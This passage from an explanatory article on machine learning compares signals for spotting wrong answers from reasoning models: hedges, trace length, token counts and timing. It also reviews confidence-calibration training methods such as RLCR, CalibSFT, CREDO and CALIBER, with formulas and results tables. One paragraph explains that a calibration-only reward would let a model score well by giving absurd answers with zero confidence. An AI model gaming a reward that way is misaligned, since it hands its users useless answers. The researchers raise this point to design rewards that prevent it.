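Other evidence that wording adds something beyond length is mixed. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, a 2026 study that controlled for length, found hedges significantly denser in wrong traces on one task but not on another. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured how the share of sentences containing a hedge correlated with accuracy. On Omni-MATH, the correlation was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was −0.10 and −0.04. The words "guess", "stuck" and "hard" were better signals. They marked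 wrong answers on both tests, including the one where length did not help predict accuracy, and no word marked right answers as reliably.

Hedges are less common in the visible answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models that hadn't been asked about their confidence hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time, so a hedge is worth taking seriously, but its absence is little reassurance.

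How much doubt a model expresses also depends on its size and training. In Nyandwi and colleagues' tests of one family of reasoning models for images, the share of traces acknowledging uncertainty fell from 66.7% in the 2-billion-weight model to 43.7% in the 32-billion-weight one. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training with GRPO markedly reduced self-correction phrases on competition problems. A count of doubtful words that is a warning in one model may therefore be normal in another.

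### Models that adjust their own effort

Developers now train many models to fit the length of their reasoning to the question. The effort setting may affect length less than this training does. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two models and found that their traces on arithmetic problems were about equally long at low and high effort. The setting had more effect on tasks with long traces, but trace length still varied far more between tasks than between effort settings.

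If a model judged difficulty perfectly and adjusted its length to match, length would be an excellent signal. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, build this link into the training data for a model that handles text and images. For a problem that gets solved in a share p of attempts, they choose example traces near a target length:

target length = (1 − p) × typical length at p = 0 + p × typical length at p = 1

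With typical lengths of 6,000 tokens for problems the model never solves and 1,000 for problems it always solves, a problem it solves 60% of the time (p = 0.6) has a target length of 0.4 × 6,000 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 3,000 tokens. If a model learned this rule exactly, its chance of success could be calculated from the length of its reasoning.

*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports that its model wrote its shortest traces on easy questions and its longest on hard ones. The study defined hard questions as those that both this model and a comparison model got wrong, and easy ones as those that both got right, so long traces went with wrong answers. In tests of visual perception, where extra reasoning helps less, average length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

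Among equally hard problems, however, the link between trace length and correctness can reverse. Chen and colleagues found that right answers had shorter traces than wrong ones on easy problems but longer traces on hard problems. A short trace on a hard problem may mean that the model stopped exploring too soon. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *When More Is Less* that the suitable length depends on the task's complexity and the model's capability.

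An overall AUROC can hide this reversal. Suppose a model gets nine of ten easy problems right, using 500 tokens for each right answer and 900 for the wrong one. It gets four of ten hard problems right, using 5,000 tokens for each right answer and 3,000 for each wrong one. Treating shorter traces as more likely to be right gives an AUROC of 63/91, or 0.69, over all 20 problems. On the hard problems alone, the AUROC is zero because every right answer has a longer trace than every wrong one.

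Rules for stopping early can cause a similar problem. The method in *Conformal Thinking* (2026) ends the reasoning when the model's confidence passes an upper threshold or when the problem looks unsolvable. A short trace could then mean either that the model's confidence was high or that the problem looked unsolvable. A caller would need to know which rule ended the reasoning before using the length.

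### Token counts and response time

When a developer hides the reasoning trace, callers can't see its wording, but they can still use its length as a signal if the API returns an exact token count or, as with Claude, enough information to estimate one. They can put that count directly into the score that adds confidence and length.

The length of a reasoning summary is not a reliable substitute for the reported token count. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared the two for Gemini models. In one setting, the visible thoughts averaged 251 words, or roughly 359 tokens, and the reported count was 4.7 times as high. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the visible text stopped growing at about 350 tokens even as the thinking budget increased, so a caller who measured only the summary would have missed most of the variation in the count.

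Token counts are only comparable within one model. *U-Space* (2026) pooled three models and found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, though the two groups' lengths overlapped heavily. On TriviaQA, the lengths formed two clusters because typical trace length differed between models. Any fixed limit, such as 5,000 tokens, would flag many right answers from a model that usually writes long traces and miss wrong answers from one that usually writes short traces.

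The link between length and error also does not mean that cutting the reasoning short would improve accuracy. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests models on computer tasks, models that used more reasoning tokens tended to complete fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.70 across ten models). But raising the effort setting from low to high improved the results of five of the ten and worsened only those of Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose score fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got into repetitive loops and ran out of steps.

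A caller with no token count at all can still time the reply, which takes roughly

time = waiting + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) / tokens per second

Both the wait and the generation speed depend on how busy the servers are. At 100 tokens per second, a 6,000-token reply takes 60 seconds. If heavy traffic halves the speed, it takes 120 seconds, as long as a 12,000-token reply at a quiet time. Web searches and other tools add further delays.

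Response time can still give some indication that an answer is wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) timed 866 replies from each of four commercial models, and wrong answers took longer in every model. But the content of the question also had a large effect on response time. Grok 4's median time was 17.4 seconds for text-only questions and 133.6 seconds for questions with a figure, so a one-minute limit would have flagged most answers to questions with figures, right or wrong.

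## Training models to report accurate confidence

A developer can train a model to report its confidence more accurately. Reply length and response time, by contrast, are by-products of answering, and callers have to use them as they are.

### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers normally gives a reward z of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence c the model states. MIT doctoral student Mehul Damani says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (2026) that this training "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty".

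Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty taken from the Brier score:

reward = z − (c − z)²

The method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states confidence c, the reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer gets 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81; at 50%, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

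If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the model's chance of being right, and that maximum is p². If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 when it states 60% and 0.20 when it states 100%. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An alternative with a 10% chance of being right would have an expected reward of at most 0.01.

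The penalty wouldn't work without the reward for being right. With the penalty alone, a model that honestly reports a 60% chance of being right would score −0.24 on average, while one that gives an absurd answer with zero confidence would get a perfect score of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could encourage this. The reward must also be large enough relative to the penalty. If the penalty were doubled, the best expected reward for a real attempt would be 2p² − p, where p is the chance of being right. This is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5, so an absurd answer would score higher on hard questions.

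A logarithmic penalty has this problem even at its normal weight. It costs −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. Honest confidence is still the best choice for any given answer, but the penalty has no upper limit. A wrong answer costs 4.6 points at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the expected reward is −0.19, so the model does better by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. A genuine attempt is the better choice only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. A larger reward for right answers lowers this threshold but can't remove it. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded scoring rules avoid the problem if the reward for being right is large enough.

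### RLCR inside and outside its training subject

Damani and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning. They trained some on mathematics and others on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from supplied paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The RLCR models output an answer, then an analysis of their uncertainty, then a confidence estimate.

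| Training | Accuracy, same subject | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
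| Mathematics, fine-tuning then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

In the correctness-only rows, accuracy and ECE add up to about 1, which means those models reported nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer, so their AUROCs are close to 0.5. RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination, though an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 on other subjects is still poor.

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point on the subject used for training. On other subjects, accuracy rose by 2.3 points after training on HotpotQA and fell by 1.6 after training on mathematics. The version in the last row first learned from 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. It had the best-calibrated confidence, but its accuracy on other subjects was 4 points below the untrained model's.

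A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right, did about as well as RLCR on the training subject. In mathematics it ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78. On other subjects its AUROC fell to 0.55 and its ECE rose to 0.33, so RLCR's main advantage is that its confidence stays more accurate on unfamiliar questions.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. The HotpotQA model rewarded only for correctness had an ECE of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it was asked to write the same analysis. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to omit the analysis.

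In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions with the same reward. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The trained model's Brier score was 0.166. Giving every answer a confidence of 35.8% would have scored worse, at 0.230, so the model's confidence must also help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

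They also compared the reward with simpler methods on five sets of factual questions. Before training, 88.5% of wrong answers had confidence above 50%. Rescaling the confidence afterwards left this share between 53% and 69%. Fine-tuning on examples cut it to 7% to 9% but lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Training with the reward cut it to 3.2% and raised accuracy by about 3 points.

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning when it was uncertain. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong one lost 2 points without the marker and nothing with it. Like the grading penalties for wrong answers, this sets a confidence threshold. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it, ignoring a penalty for repeating the marker. Using the marker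 therefore raises the expected reward when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may have come from more replies including a final answer line, up from 59% to almost 100%.

### Confidence stuck on a few values

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model sometimes states. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on confidence priors, sampled three open models before any confidence training and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%. They prove that the push towards a value depends on how often the model already uses it:

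push = share of attempts that state the value × (its expected score − the average score)

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 attempts and 50% in the other one. Under the squared penalty, stating 95% has an expected score of −0.45 and stating 50% has −0.25. The push towards 50% is about 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 25 times as strong.

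This helps explain why confidence can stay high after RLCR. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and replaced the confidence stated in each response with the midpoint between two numbers: the percentage of the 50 that were correct, and 100% if that response was correct or 0% if it was wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, correct responses get 80% and wrong ones get 30%, so the average across responses is still 60%. The researchers used equal numbers of training examples for each confidence value and trained the model to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

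| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

On other subjects, CalibSFT alone improved calibration but worsened discrimination. Adding it before RLCR improved both without reducing accuracy, and adding it before the four other reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tested did the same on average. RLCR alone finished with a higher AUROC than the untrained model, which is hard to reconcile with its flat AUROC during training.

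Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoid written numbers altogether. Their method, CREDO, adds two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is computed from the probabilities that the model gives them after its answer:

c = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a confidence of 0.75. This score can take almost any value, so there are few ties.

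The token pair also makes training more direct. When a model writes "0.9" and receives a reward, the reward measures how well 0.9 scored but doesn't indicate whether the confidence should be higher or lower. Because CREDO's confidence is a smooth function of the model's weights, the training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects the squared error and adjust the weights to reduce it. The target is again the midpoint between an attempt's result and the success rate of its group. CREDO still uses a reward to train the answers, but surprising attempts, such as confident mistakes, have more influence on training.

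The next table shows how Qwen3-8B did on mathematics after training on either mathematics or code.

| Method | Accuracy, trained on mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, trained on code | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 56.4% | 0.335 | 0.734 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 51.5% | 0.170 | 0.815 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 56.0% | 0.117 | 0.855 |

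CREDO improved calibration and discrimination in both cases, and accuracy rose or stayed about the same. RLCR lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points here, more than in Damani and colleagues' tests. When the caller kept only the most confident half of the mathematics answers, 98.6% were right with CREDO and 95.2% with RLCR. The caller could also choose from 372 confidence thresholds with CREDO, compared with 15 with RLCR.

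Much of this benefit is available without CREDO's full training. In one run, the researchers attached a small confidence predictor to the correctness-only model and got an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, close to CREDO's 0.094 and 0.933 in the same comparison. They also raised the correctness-only model's AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining, by averaging the possible confidence digits, weighted by probability, instead of using the number the model wrote. This barely changed its ECE.

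CREDO and the digit average both need token probabilities. A caller without access to them would see only "high" or "low" from CREDO, so the developer of a closed model would have to return the computed score.

### Separate estimates before and after reasoning

*CALIBER*, from Cohere's research lab, trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. If six of eight attempts at a question succeed, the target before reasoning is 75% for all eight, because nothing yet distinguishes the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. After reasoning, the target is 100% for the six right answers and 0% for the two wrong ones. Training rewards correct answers as usual and penalizes each estimate separately by the square of its distance from the target.

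The researchers trained two models on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The results are for the second estimate.

| Model and method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness only | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 64.5% | 0.317 | 0.674 |
| 7B, RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 | 63.6% | 0.161 | 0.814 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 |
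| 30B, correctness only | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 57.4% | 0.418 | 0.509 |
| 30B, RLCR | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 56.2% | 0.144 | 0.808 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |

CALIBER had better calibration than RLCR in all four cases but better discrimination in only two. In mathematics, its accuracy was 0.9 to 1.6 points lower than that of correctness-only training. Another method in the comparison, in which the model gives its confidence only before reasoning, had an ECE of 0.023 in the 30B model but an AUROC of 0.508. These results closely resemble those of Model C, which gave every answer the same confidence.

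CALIBER's confidence estimates before and after reasoning are usually close. On subjects outside the training data, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5 points after reasoning when it was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong. The model seems to base most of its final estimate on the question. Swapping the two estimates' training targets raised the 30B model's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.111 to 0.256 but lowered its AUROC only from 0.857 to 0.840, so matching each target to its position mainly helps calibration.

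The models were still badly overconfident on very hard facts after training. The 7B model answered 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and its ECE with CALIBER was 0.296. That is much better than the 0.789 after correctness-only training, but it implies an average confidence of about 35%.

### Teaching a model to state a probe's score

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses a probe only to prepare training data, so callers get the benefit of the probe without needing access to the model's activations.

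The researchers fitted a probe to Qwen3-14B's activations just before the answer, using TriviaQA questions with known answers. They then sampled 20 traces per question and replaced every stated confidence with the probe's score. In the trace that wrongly answered York, this changed the stated confidence from 85 to 66. A judge model rejected traces whose wording no longer fitted the number, and the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining traces. Callers could then read the confidence from the fine-tuned model's ordinary output.

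The table compares this method with alternatives on TriviaQA and three other sets of factual questions.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy, TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.825 | 25.8% | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original, rescaled on TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.013 | 0.825 | 25.8% | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on each question's success rate | 75.0% | 0.093 | 0.878 | 27.8% | 0.227 | 0.747 |
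| ConfTuner | 73.7% | 0.048 | 0.913 | 25.8% | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Trained on the probe's scores | 74.9% | 0.024 | 0.928 | 27.9% | 0.113 | 0.783 |

Rescaling fixed calibration on TriviaQA but helped much less on the other sets, and it didn't improve discrimination on any of them. Training on the probe's scores improved both calibration and discrimination. ConfTuner, which directly trains the final confidence to reduce the Brier score, had slightly worse calibration on the other sets but better discrimination. The 2-point gain in accuracy came from fine-tuning the pretrained version, since the same fine-tuning without the probe's scores also produced it.

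The success rate was a more accurate label than the probe's score, but training on it produced a less reliable model. The researchers suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they come from information already in the activations. A success rate also reflects variation that the model can only memorize question by question during training.

The better AUROC mostly reflects which questions the model can answer. Among different answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.65, and using the probe to choose an answer worked about as well as a majority vote. The method also doesn't catch consistent mistakes. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, when the model chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, average confidence from every source was still between 65% and 89%.

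### General-purpose models and released products

The squared penalty doesn't require a long reasoning trace. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA outputs averaged 92 tokens after correctness-only training and 249 after RLCR, closer in length to a short explanation than to a typical reasoning trace. When Guo and colleagues repeated the marker experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, it flagged almost the same share of errors.

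Confidence training is also older than today's reasoning models. Damani and colleagues cite work from 2022 that fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict its own success rate, and ConfTuner was designed for models that don't reason at length. But these experiments don't show whether reasoning or general-purpose models benefit more. Testing this would require giving the same confidence training to a matched pair of reasoning and general-purpose models, or to one hybrid model with reasoning on and off.

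None of these studies reports that a developer has used its method in a commercial model. The trained models that Damani and colleagues published are small research models. *CALIBER* has the closest link to a product because its models share the architectures of Cohere's Command R7B and North Mini Code, but it describes experiments, not an update to either. A developer could use such training without announcing it. Either way, callers can measure the accuracy of a model's stated confidence on questions with known answers.
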